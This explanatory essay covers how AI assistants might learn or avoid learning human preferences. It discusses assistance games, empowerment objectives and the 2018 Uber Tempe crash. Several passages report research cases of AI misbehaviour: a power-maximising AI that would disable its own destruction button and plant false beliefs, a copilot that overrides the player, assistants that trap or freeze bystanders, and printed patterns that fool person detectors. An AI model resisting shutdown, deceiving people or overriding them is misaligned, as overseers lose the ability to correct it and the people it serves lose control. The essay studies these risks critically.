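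Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty gives people an off switch only while the machine still has something to learn from them. But Russell is right that losing it does serious harm only if the machine has learned something badly wrong and can't unlearn it. Astral Codex Ten also describes this as the point on which they differ. A designer could easily write a list for dinners that is long enough to include fasting, but nobody knows how to check that a list is long enough for everything a very powerful AI might do.

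Critics had complained that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because designers now have to write down the correct rule for learning preferences. Russell compared this to complaining about someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number and writes down a method for calculating it instead. Yudkowsky agreed in the exchange that this is progress, because a rule that could correctly learn all human preferences is "almost-certainly much simpler than all of human preference". So on the 2012 dispute, he and Dmytry agree that a short route to a complicated goal probably exists, and Yudkowsky doubts only that anybody knows one.

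### Someone who always takes the cake

A longer list of possible tastes doesn't help a machine cook that misreads behaviour. A polite diner and an enthusiastic one both leave clean plates, and the cook can tell them apart only by assuming something about manners. Could it learn such assumptions from behaviour too, if it watched for long enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including the person's intelligence, habits and weaknesses. A machine sees only the actions, and has to explain them by combining a planner with a set of wants. Imagine someone who takes cake whenever anybody offers it:

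| What the person wants | How they pursue it |
|---|---|
| Cake | Well |
| Nothing at all | They take cake by reflex, whatever they want |
| To do exactly what they are doing at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what they are doing at each moment | They fail every time |
| To avoid cake | They always choose what suits them worst |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour. A friend might offer a sixth, that the person wants to lose weight but gives in to temptation. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner turns those wants into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the wants and always produce the observed behaviour. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

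When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest, a rule philosophers call Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and found that the rule doesn't favour the right explanation. Any complete explanation can be used to calculate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanation by reflex is that description plus a few extra symbols, so it is about as short as possible. So are the explanations in which the person wants only to do, or only to avoid, whatever they are doing. The explanation in which the person hates cake and always chooses badly differs from the ordinary one, in which they love cake, by two minus signs, one in front of the wants and one in front of the planner.

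A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each human weakness is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's taste in chocolate would have to separate the effect of taste on their offer from the effect of the number. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds when the questions come in a different order. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this part of the case but don't prove it.

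Critics on LessWrong replied that Occam's razor may be sufficient. They suggested that the shortest description of someone's behaviour may be one that generates it from what they want and how they pursue it. The explanation by reflex would then contain the realistic explanation plus unnecessary parts, so a search through programs from shortest to longest would find the realistic one first. The critics also pointed out that anyone can reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out, including in physics, where Occam's razor still works well. Defenders of the theorem answered that laws and starting conditions separate naturally in physics, whereas wants and planning may not. They doubted that the brain contains a single reward that drives what people do.

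If brains do work as the critics suppose, their reply rules out the reflex explanation. The reversed explanation is harder to rule out, because it may be only a few bits longer than the realistic one, and changing the programming language can shift the comparison by more than that. This wouldn't trouble a physicist, because both versions of a theory make the same predictions. But a cook with the reversed explanation would predict the diner's behaviour perfectly and serve the dinners they hate. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a follow-up to the theorem, also distinguishes between explaining people's behaviour to predict it and learning their preferences to satisfy them.

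Assistance games are still possible despite the theorem, because their designers supply a model of how people choose. The one-line formula with β already excludes the person who always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. But the one-line formula treats mistakes as random, so a system using it would interpret a lifelong habit of taking cake as a great love of cake, even if the habit was a mistake.

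Looking inside a person's head might reveal wants that her behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with him and want him to win, having judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She acts the same way in both cases, but a machine that could read her reasoning could tell which she wanted. It would first have to know which signals in her brain stand for Bob, the cards and the money.

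### Building a house without seeing the plan

For years researchers tried assistance games only on tiny problems, with around ten possible rewards or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game where players build things out of blocks. A person sees the plan of a house as a transparent blueprint, and an AI assistant helps them build it without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct block placed or removed and lose a point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so picking one out would take over 1,300 bits if all were equally likely, more than twice what it takes to rank 100 dishes. But real houses have walls and roofs, so the assistant can guess a lot about the plan from a few blocks.

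An ordinary trial-and-error learning method failed. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then adapted AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. Their version, AssistanceZero, predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and uses both predictions to plan its own moves.

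The assistant trained with a simulated person, so the researchers had to choose a model of human behaviour. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of them. Models that pursued the reward rationally, with no human data, predicted real people's actions badly. One of them finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with some planning and closely matched people's pace. Assistants trained with the purely rational models did worst, which fits the idea that much depends on the assumptions about how people choose.

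For comparison, the researchers trained a second assistant to imitate the expert helper, much as developers train language models on examples of good answers. They tested both assistants with the simulated person and then with 16 real participants. After a practice build, each participant built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert.

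| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness, rated 1 to 5 by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| AI that imitates the expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. It could do this because removing a block was evidence about the person's plan, even though nobody had programmed it to treat a removed block as a message.

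These results are good evidence that a machine can work usefully towards a detailed goal it has to infer, but the case was unusually easy in other respects. The blueprint was complete before the session began and didn't change, whereas a diner may not know what they want until they taste it. The assistant also didn't have to work out which player was the human. Its only actions were to move, place or break blocks, or do nothing. It couldn't ask questions, so the experiment didn't test the trade-off between guessing and asking.

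The reward also depends only on progress towards the finished house, not on who builds it. In one variant of the failed method, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward removes that incentive, but the assistant still gets no reward for leaving a wall for a person who enjoys building. An assistant will respect the person's wish to build only if designers include it among the possible rewards.

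Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for language models. The actions would be messages, one model would play a person with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain by asking good questions and would gain less by fooling the simulated person, because the judge would know the real task. But a language model would stand in for the human throughout training, so the assistant would learn to help people only as well as that model resembled them.

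*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) includes a check of this kind for shopping. People in Britain and the United States took part in two studies. Some played the assistant, to provide a human baseline for the models, and others played the shopper, to test whether the simulated shopper behaved like a real one. Each person did only one task, which is enough to compare behaviour in a shop but not to see whether an assistant learns someone's tastes over months.

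### Reasons behind preferences

All of this work assumes that people have preferences and that a good assistant satisfies them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often while deciding, and that a ranking alone leaves out those reasons.

The reasons behind people's choices matter when a machine faces a new situation. Suppose two diners make identical choices in restaurants and never order pork, one because of their religion and the other because they dislike the taste. From these choices alone, a robot cook can't tell which of them would refuse a dessert made with pork gelatine and which would refuse a vegetarian sausage that tastes like pork. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples better,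 but the data fit equally well with a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else, which is no help in deciding what to buy next.

They also deny that everyone can always rank their options. Someone choosing between a poor life in a democracy and a comfortable one under a dictatorship may find neither better, but not find them equally good either. A single number for each option can't represent this. They instead model choice in three steps. People judge the options by separate standards, such as health and beauty, weigh those judgments against one another as far as they can, and then decide. Language models might supply approximate meanings for the standards, because they have learned how people use words like "healthy".

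Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more optimistic than Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved the theorem about cake. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Many apparent mistakes can then be interpreted as shortcuts, and a choice made after long thought counts for more than a hasty one, so grabbing cake on the way to a train is weak evidence of a love of cake. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely hard to apply.

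*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. A machine that aims only to satisfy people's expressed preferences could therefore succeed by changing what they want, and its measure of success wouldn't show that it had done so. Even without such influence, preferences change and conflict. A diner may want chips tonight and lower blood pressure by Christmas, and a record of their choices doesn't settle which preference the cook should follow.

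Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the matter should help to agree on them. They still see a place for learned rewards in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. The objection is therefore weaker for a robot that only cooks than for an assistant that helps with a person's whole life.

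The two approaches differ most clearly when the machine already knows what the diner wants. In an assistance game, a machine cook stops asking once it is sure enough, unless its designers have allowed for diners who like to choose. A cook that follows the standards of a good waiter may still offer the menu and let the diner choose.

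## Widening people's options without learning their tastes: empowerment

Some researchers want AI assistants that only increase what a person can bring about and leave the person to choose, much as a waiter can offer a menu without knowing what the diner likes. Such an assistant would never ask or guess what the person wants, whereas the machine in an assistance game tries to find out. This is the most literal version of Dmytry's suggestion, because the assistant's goal contains no tastes.

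To build such a machine, designers need a way to measure how much a person can bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one in 2005 and called it empowerment. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues turned it into a method of assistance and tested it with people.

### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the state of the world that results:

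E(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of actions of some fixed length, and S is the state at the end of it. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I is the number of bits by which learning the person's actions would reduce an observer's uncertainty about S. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the person might choose each sequence. These probabilities are used only in the calculation, and the person doesn't have to act according to them.

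In a deterministic world, the actions determine the result, so the last term is zero. The first term is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. If a diner can press a button for any of 8 dishes and always gets the right one, the diner's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If an AI extends the kitchen to produce 16 dishes, the diner's empowerment rises to 4 bits.

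Options count only as far as the person can rely on them. With two buttons and a kitchen that sends out the wrong dish one time in ten, the diner has 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. If the kitchen ignores the buttons and picks dishes at random, the diner has 0 bits, however many dishes there are. Options also have to lead to different outcomes. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that controls four doors, one too small for the person to get through and two that lead to the same room. The robot gains nothing by opening all four, because two open doors already give the person access to every room they can enter.

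### Eight inedible dishes

Adding 8 dishes to the original 8 raises the diner's empowerment from 3 bits to 4, even if the new dishes are inedible. This is harmless while the AI only adds dishes, since the diner can still order the old ones, but it matters when the AI has to choose which dishes to offer. Adding four delicious dishes instead would bring the total to 12, or about 3.6 bits, so an AI that could make only one of these additions would pick the eight inedible dishes. It would even replace the 8 original dishes with 9 inedible ones, because log₂ 9 is about 3.2.

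*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by dropping the maximum from the formula and calculating the mutual information from the way the person actually behaves. The paper calls the result effective empowerment. A diner who orders the 8 good dishes equally often and never touches the others has 3 bits both before and after the extension, so the AI gains nothing by adding inedible food.

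So some knowledge of taste does return, but it comes from the diner's orders and nobody has to write it down. The machine uses the orders only to calculate how much they affect what happens. This solves the problem of the inedible dishes, but now people with strong preferences score lower than people with none. Someone who orders curry every night has an effective empowerment of 0 bits. A diner who orders curry half the time and splits the other half evenly among seven other dishes has 2.4 bits, which rises to 2.8 if the AI takes curry off the menu and the diner then orders the other seven equally often.

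Myers and colleagues prove that, for an AI that looks far enough ahead, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the average reward the person gets, where β again measures how reliably the person chooses well. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises the lower bound on that average reward. But the proof assumes that the person is equally likely to want any state, and it averages over all these possible wants, so a craving for the inedible dishes counts as much as a love of curry. That is a fair assumption for an AI that knows nothing about people, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a diner with ordinary tastes.

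### Clearing a path and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues first simulated a person trying to walk to a goal on a grid while shut in by heavy blocks. A robot could move the blocks and see everything except the goal. One version of the robot maximised the person's empowerment, which it estimated by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and counting the distinct states they ended in. Other versions watched the person and tried to infer the goal.

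| Robot | Success with the person shut in a corner | Success with the person shut in at the centre | Average steps to the goal from the centre, if successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all possible squares | 90% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |

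When inference failed, the robot had put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no sign of its mistake, so nothing more happened until time ran out. The empowering robot didn't guess at the goal, so it couldn't get stuck on a wrong one, but it got people to their goals more slowly than a robot with a short, correct list of goals.

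Next, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the flags adjusted the player's commands. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only to land successfully, and 50 with one that also earned a small bonus for empowerment. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second, which slowed and steadied the craft so they could steer it.

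The bonus roughly estimated the player's empowerment by measuring how much the craft's final position varied over ten random flights. Since the player and the copilot flew the same craft, it couldn't separate the player's control from the copilot's. Du and colleagues also had to keep the bonus's weight small, because when they raised it too far, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and a landed one can't, so an AI that maximises options has a reason to prevent the landing that the player wants.

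Myers and colleagues raise the same worry with a more serious example. A couple who have a child can go to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children. People often want options in order to use them up, and even eating dinner ends the choice of what to have.

Sampling possible futures works on a small grid but breaks down when there are too many futures. Myers and colleagues instead trained neural networks to predict later states with and without the person's latest action as an input. The difference between the predictions estimates how much the action mattered, and the assistant learned to make that difference large. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91. The cook scored 69 with an assistant that moved at random, 39 with one that inferred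 a reward from behaviour, and 5 with the earlier method from *AvE*. The empowering assistant also came first in the two other kitchens, by smaller margins.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. The method is meant to make the assistant follow the cook's lead in this way. The scores are weaker evidence against inferring people's goals, because in the cramped kitchen the inferring assistant did worse than one that moved at random. A year later, Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistance game in Minecraft with real people, using a much stronger method of inference.

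### Writing only the obvious part

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models that help programmers. They reason that a programmer who types a line anyone could have predicted isn't deciding anything, so the assistant should write such lines and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

To train the assistant, the researchers took finished programs, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to calculate how likely the text after the cut was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, which was 1 in 16 in the test with real users. A robot cook trained this way would boil the water for the pasta and then wait for the person to choose the sauce.

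Eighteen programmers used the empowering assistant and an untrained one for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. The untrained one could suggest at most 20 tokens, or fragments of words, at a time. Fourteen programmers said they would rather use the empowering assistant. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In a separate test with a simulated programmer, empowerment training more than doubled the share of problems solved with one of the models, compared with the best alternative.

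Some of the benefit for real users may have come from fewer and shorter suggestions, since the study had no comparison assistant that was equally brief for some other reason. All the tasks were competition problems, which differ from most programming work. A language model, standing in for the human, wrote the programs used for training.

Here, the knowledge about people is in the model used to judge what is obvious. Predicting a line of code requires knowing how programmers write, and predicting "milk in the tea" requires knowing tea drinkers. Even a correct prediction may be unwelcome, since someone who has the same breakfast every day may not want it to arrive before they ask.

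### Counting goals instead of outcomes

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures what a person can do by how likely they are to reach various goals. A goal is any set of states that someone might want to reach, such as all those in which they are eating soup. For each goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for their mistakes and for what others are likely to do. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

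Squaring the probabilities makes outcomes count for more when a person can bring them about reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, can give any one of them a probability of one half. The squares are a quarter each and add up to 1, which gives 0 bits.

Allowing for mistakes changes the kitchen example. Suppose a diner chooses by the exp(βU) formula with β = 2, and values the dish they want at 1 and every other dish at 0. They pick the right dish 51% of the time from a menu of 8, but only 33% of the time from a menu of 16. Doubling the menu therefore lowers their power from 1.08 bits to 0.80, and their power is highest with about six dishes. This gives the AI a reason not to add the eight inedible dishes, but the reason would be the same if they were delicious.

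To tell the two apart, the AI needs a suitable list of goals. Heitzig and Potham require the list to cover everything that could happen, and they hope to derive it from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. A designer could list each edible dish as a separate goal and group all the inedible ones into a single goal. For a diner who makes no mistakes, the extended kitchen would then be worth 3.2 bits instead of 4. This takes general knowledge of what humans can eat, but the AI still needn't know anything about this particular diner.

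A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), suggests that the AI could also weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and update the weights as it observes the person. By changing how fast the AI learns, designers could choose anything between a purely empowering machine and an assistant that plays an assistance game.

They also work out how an AI that maximises their measure would behave in simple situations. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI does best to ask for confirmation once and then obey. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose the power its help gives them. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour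 is undesirable, since it would occur only where it increased human power by their measure. But if the measure is wrong, that is when people would most need the button the AI had disabled.

The 2025 proposal includes one small experiment, in which a locked door separates a simulated person from part of a grid. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without guessing where the person wanted to go.

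### Other people in the room

An AI that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in this share of the layouts:

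| What the assistant can do | It maximises the user's empowerment | It infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push the boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull the boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Their definition counts any loss, however small, so the percentages don't show how much control the bystanders lost. In the recordings, one assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Another left the bystander boxed into a corner because the user never needed to go there.

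Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the goal. The empowering assistants expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to freeze anyone. Both methods can therefore harm bystanders, and in these grids goal inference did more harm than empowerment when the assistant could freeze people.

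An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's goal. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant that empowered only the user had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much each person's options should count when they conflict.

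Heitzig and Potham propose a rule that favours people with few options. For each person, the AI calculates 2 to the power of −W, where W is that person's power in bits, and it tries to keep the sum of these values low. Suppose two people each have a choice of two dishes. No gain for one of them, however large, can make up for taking away the other's choice. With more people, this protection can fail. Three such people give a total of 1.5. If the AI takes away one person's choice and gives the other two people five dishes each, the total falls to 1.4, so under this rule the AI should do it. Heitzig and Potham show that raising one parameter in the rule protects a person's last choice against gains by a larger group, but the designers have to choose its value.

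### What the designers must still specify

The formula for empowerment contains no tastes, but to use it, designers have to decide which differences between the resulting states, S, count. Suppose the diner can add any whole number of grams of salt from 0 to 15, and the AI treats each amount as a different result. The 8 dishes become 128, and the diner's empowerment rises from 3 bits to 7. Adding a salt cellar therefore raises empowerment as much as adding 120 new dishes. To decide which of these plates count as the same dinner, a designer needs some of the knowledge about taste that the method was supposed to do without.

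The designers must also fix the length of the sequence A. A kitchen with 8 dishes offers 3 bits of choice over one evening and 21 bits over a week. An AI that looks ahead only to the end of the evening has no reason to save flour for tomorrow. Yang and colleagues measured empowerment over three steps. An AI that maximizes empowerment over several decades might do best to refuse the diner butter, so that the diner lives longer and makes more choices.

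Finally, the AI has to know whose actions A contains. The mathematics also works for a cat, a thermostat or another robot, since each of them affects what happens next. In the experiments, the researchers told the machine which moves were the person's. Myers and colleagues list this as a main limitation, because people's actions may be hard to observe outside a simulation. Heitzig and Potham expect the question of who counts as human to arise once such systems affect very large numbers of people, but it already arose in the grids of Yang and colleagues, which had only one user and one bystander. Both stood for people, but the assistant's goal included only the user's actions, so it treated the bystander as part of the surroundings.

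## Recognising people on the road: the 2018 Tempe crash

Self-driving cars have to detect people themselves, unlike the assistants in the empowerment experiments. This makes them a good test of cousin_it's objection that an AI must recognise people before it can let them decide anything, and that recognising them takes complexity. The car's task is also much easier than a friendly AI's, because it only has to work out where pedestrians are and which way they are going, not what they want out of life.

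On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

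### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

Uber's system monitored the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It sorted the objects it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", for unknown objects. It then predicted each object's path from where the object had already been and the usual goal of objects in its category. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, that goal was to continue along the lane. The system gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were.

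Whenever the system changed an object's category, it discarded the record of where that object had been. This is how it classified Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
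| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

She was walking across the road all this time. Each time the system changed her category, it treated her as a new object with no earlier positions, so it couldn't work out her speed. When it kept a category for a moment, it predicted that she would move along the lane with the traffic. None of its predictions put her in front of the car until the last second and a half before the crash.

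The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have helped much. It assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk, and there was none here. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The software made no provision for jaywalking, although Uber knew that people do it. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings.

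A cruder system might have done better, because foreseeing the collision only required detecting that something was crossing the road at walking pace and projecting its path. Uber's system had that information but lost it each time it reclassified the pedestrian.

### One second without braking

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before responding, as Uber had designed it to. This delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (7 metres per second squared), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within both limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently,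 even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms. It feared that the system would detect dangers that weren't there and manoeuvre violently.

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk as contributing factors. The car's failure to recognise Herzberg was therefore one of several failures, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash despite it.

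A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows the effect of the late recognition. At 44.6 mph, a car that keeps within both limits needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. With 2.1 seconds to go, the system still classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling in the next lane. When it recognised the emergency, it had about 22 metres left. Braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the system brake to soften a collision, and raised the second limit from 5 to 20. Under those rules, the same late recognition would have led to an impact at about 23 mph.

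Unnecessary braking is dangerous too. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times. The NTSB didn't say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these collisions, but a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag puts the driver behind it at risk.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. An ordinary family car in 2017 could evidently recognise a woman with a bicycle.

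### How much complexity it takes

Uber later fed the sensor data from the crash into the software it was using in September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that the new version classified Herzberg correctly from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber's engineers had had six months to study the crash, which weakens this evidence. Uber also said that removing the delay hadn't increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop of roads in Pittsburgh.

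Better evidence came from Waymo, a sister company of Google. By 2025 its taxis were carrying paying passengers around Phoenix and its suburbs, including Tempe, with nobody at the wheel. No company could do that for long without reliably recognising pedestrians, including jaywalkers.

The detectors can also be small. One that finds people and dozens of other kinds of object in photographs has about three million learned numbers, which at 16 bits each take up roughly 50 million bits, or 6 megabytes. So cousin_it was right that recognising people takes complexity, far more than the 40 bits in Dmytry's label. But 6 megabytes is only about a ten-thousandth of the 68 gigabytes that everyone's lasting tastes in 100 dishes might fill. Pointing to people and letting them choose would therefore make the goal much shorter, if a detector of this kind were good enough to do the pointing. faul_sname's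 remark that friendly AI would be much easier if this were the biggest problem also looks sound, since a student can now download such a detector in a few seconds.

Learned detectors still make mistakes, particularly with people who are far away, partly hidden or in poor light. Researchers who tested eight pedestrian detectors in 2023 found that they missed children more often than adults. People can also fool detectors on purpose. In 2019, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium used a computer to search for a pattern that would lower a popular detector's confidence score for people, and printed it on a square of cardboard. The detector mostly failed to detect people who held the square in front of their bodies, although any human could see them. Other groups have since put such patterns on T-shirts. A pattern made for one detector often works less well on another, and developers can train a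 detector to resist known patterns, but nobody has shown how to rule out new ones.

Ordinary pedestrians don't look for ways to become invisible to cars, so this weakness is a minor problem in a taxi. It would be serious if an AI's goal depended on the detector and the AI could gain by fooling it.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Dmytry argued in *Complexity based moral values* that a friendly AI doesn't have to recognise people precisely. It needs a very broad definition of a person, so that it never mistakes a person for something else. If it also mistakes dolphins for people, he wrote, that "won't be a big problem". An AI that makes paperclips needs a very narrow definition of a paperclip, because otherwise a person holding two sheets of paper together would count as one.

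He thought the narrow kind was much harder to write. His example was a Soviet factory trying to maximise its paperclip output on paper. He thought it was ridiculously hard to define paperclips so that such a factory would make anything at all, but that defining a person had not been particularly hard.

endoself's reply, that a small mistake matters much more in a friendly goal than in a paperclip goal, holds whichever definition is harder to write. Another commenter, othercriteria, doubted that the paperclip maker needs a definition in the first place. People would call a machine a paperclip maximiser once they noticed the paperclips piling up, whatever was going on inside it. If that is right, a machine can be dangerous without any definition, but one that is supposed to let people decide can't do without some way of telling who they are.

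Dmytry's advice to prefer false alarms to misses is sensible for a car. If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance that a person is ahead exceeds about 1 in 10,000. But in a street full of blowing rubbish, a car following this rule would brake constantly. Uber's engineers faced this problem and added a delay to keep the car from reacting to false alarms, but on Mill Avenue the delay also suppressed a real one. A definition that is too broad may not stay broad in practice, because the people who have to live with its false alarms will find some way to ignore them, and they may ignore real alarms as well.

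### A vote for every dolphin

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the AI does for those it counts as people. If it only avoids harming them, dolphins are easy to accommodate. Ships would have to slow down in places and some fishing fleets would have to change their nets, which many people would consider an improvement.

But Dmytry wanted the AI to let people decide, and giving someone a say reduces everyone else's. Dolphins wouldn't matter much here either, because there are so few of them compared with 8.2 billion humans, but chickens would. Farmers keep well over 20 billion chickens at any one time, so if each had a vote equal to a human's, humans would have fewer than three votes in ten. Chickens don't vote, but an AI that infers preferences from behaviour could easily work out what they want, and would then plan a world that suits them.

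*Arguments Against Speciesism*, an essay on the moral status of animals, reviews the criteria people propose for deciding whose interests count, including moral reasoning, the ability to return favours, human-like intelligence, self-awareness, plans for the future and the capacity to suffer. None of these gives a human infant, or someone with late-stage dementia, more consideration than a cow, a pig or a chicken. The only criterion on the list that can is whom we happen to care about. A designer who sets the threshold low enough to include every human by their abilities will therefore include many farm animals too.

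The designer could use membership of the human species as the test for who has a say. That would include infants and exclude chickens, and it is roughly what the law does. Whatever its merits as a moral principle, the test would work well enough today, but it would wrongly exclude any non-human mind that deserves a say.

Giving animals a fraction of a vote doesn't avoid the difficulty. By one estimate there are 20 quadrillion ants, so at a millionth of a vote each, they would outvote humanity by more than two to one. The designers would have to choose the weights carefully, and that is the kind of moral judgment they were meant to avoid by letting people decide.

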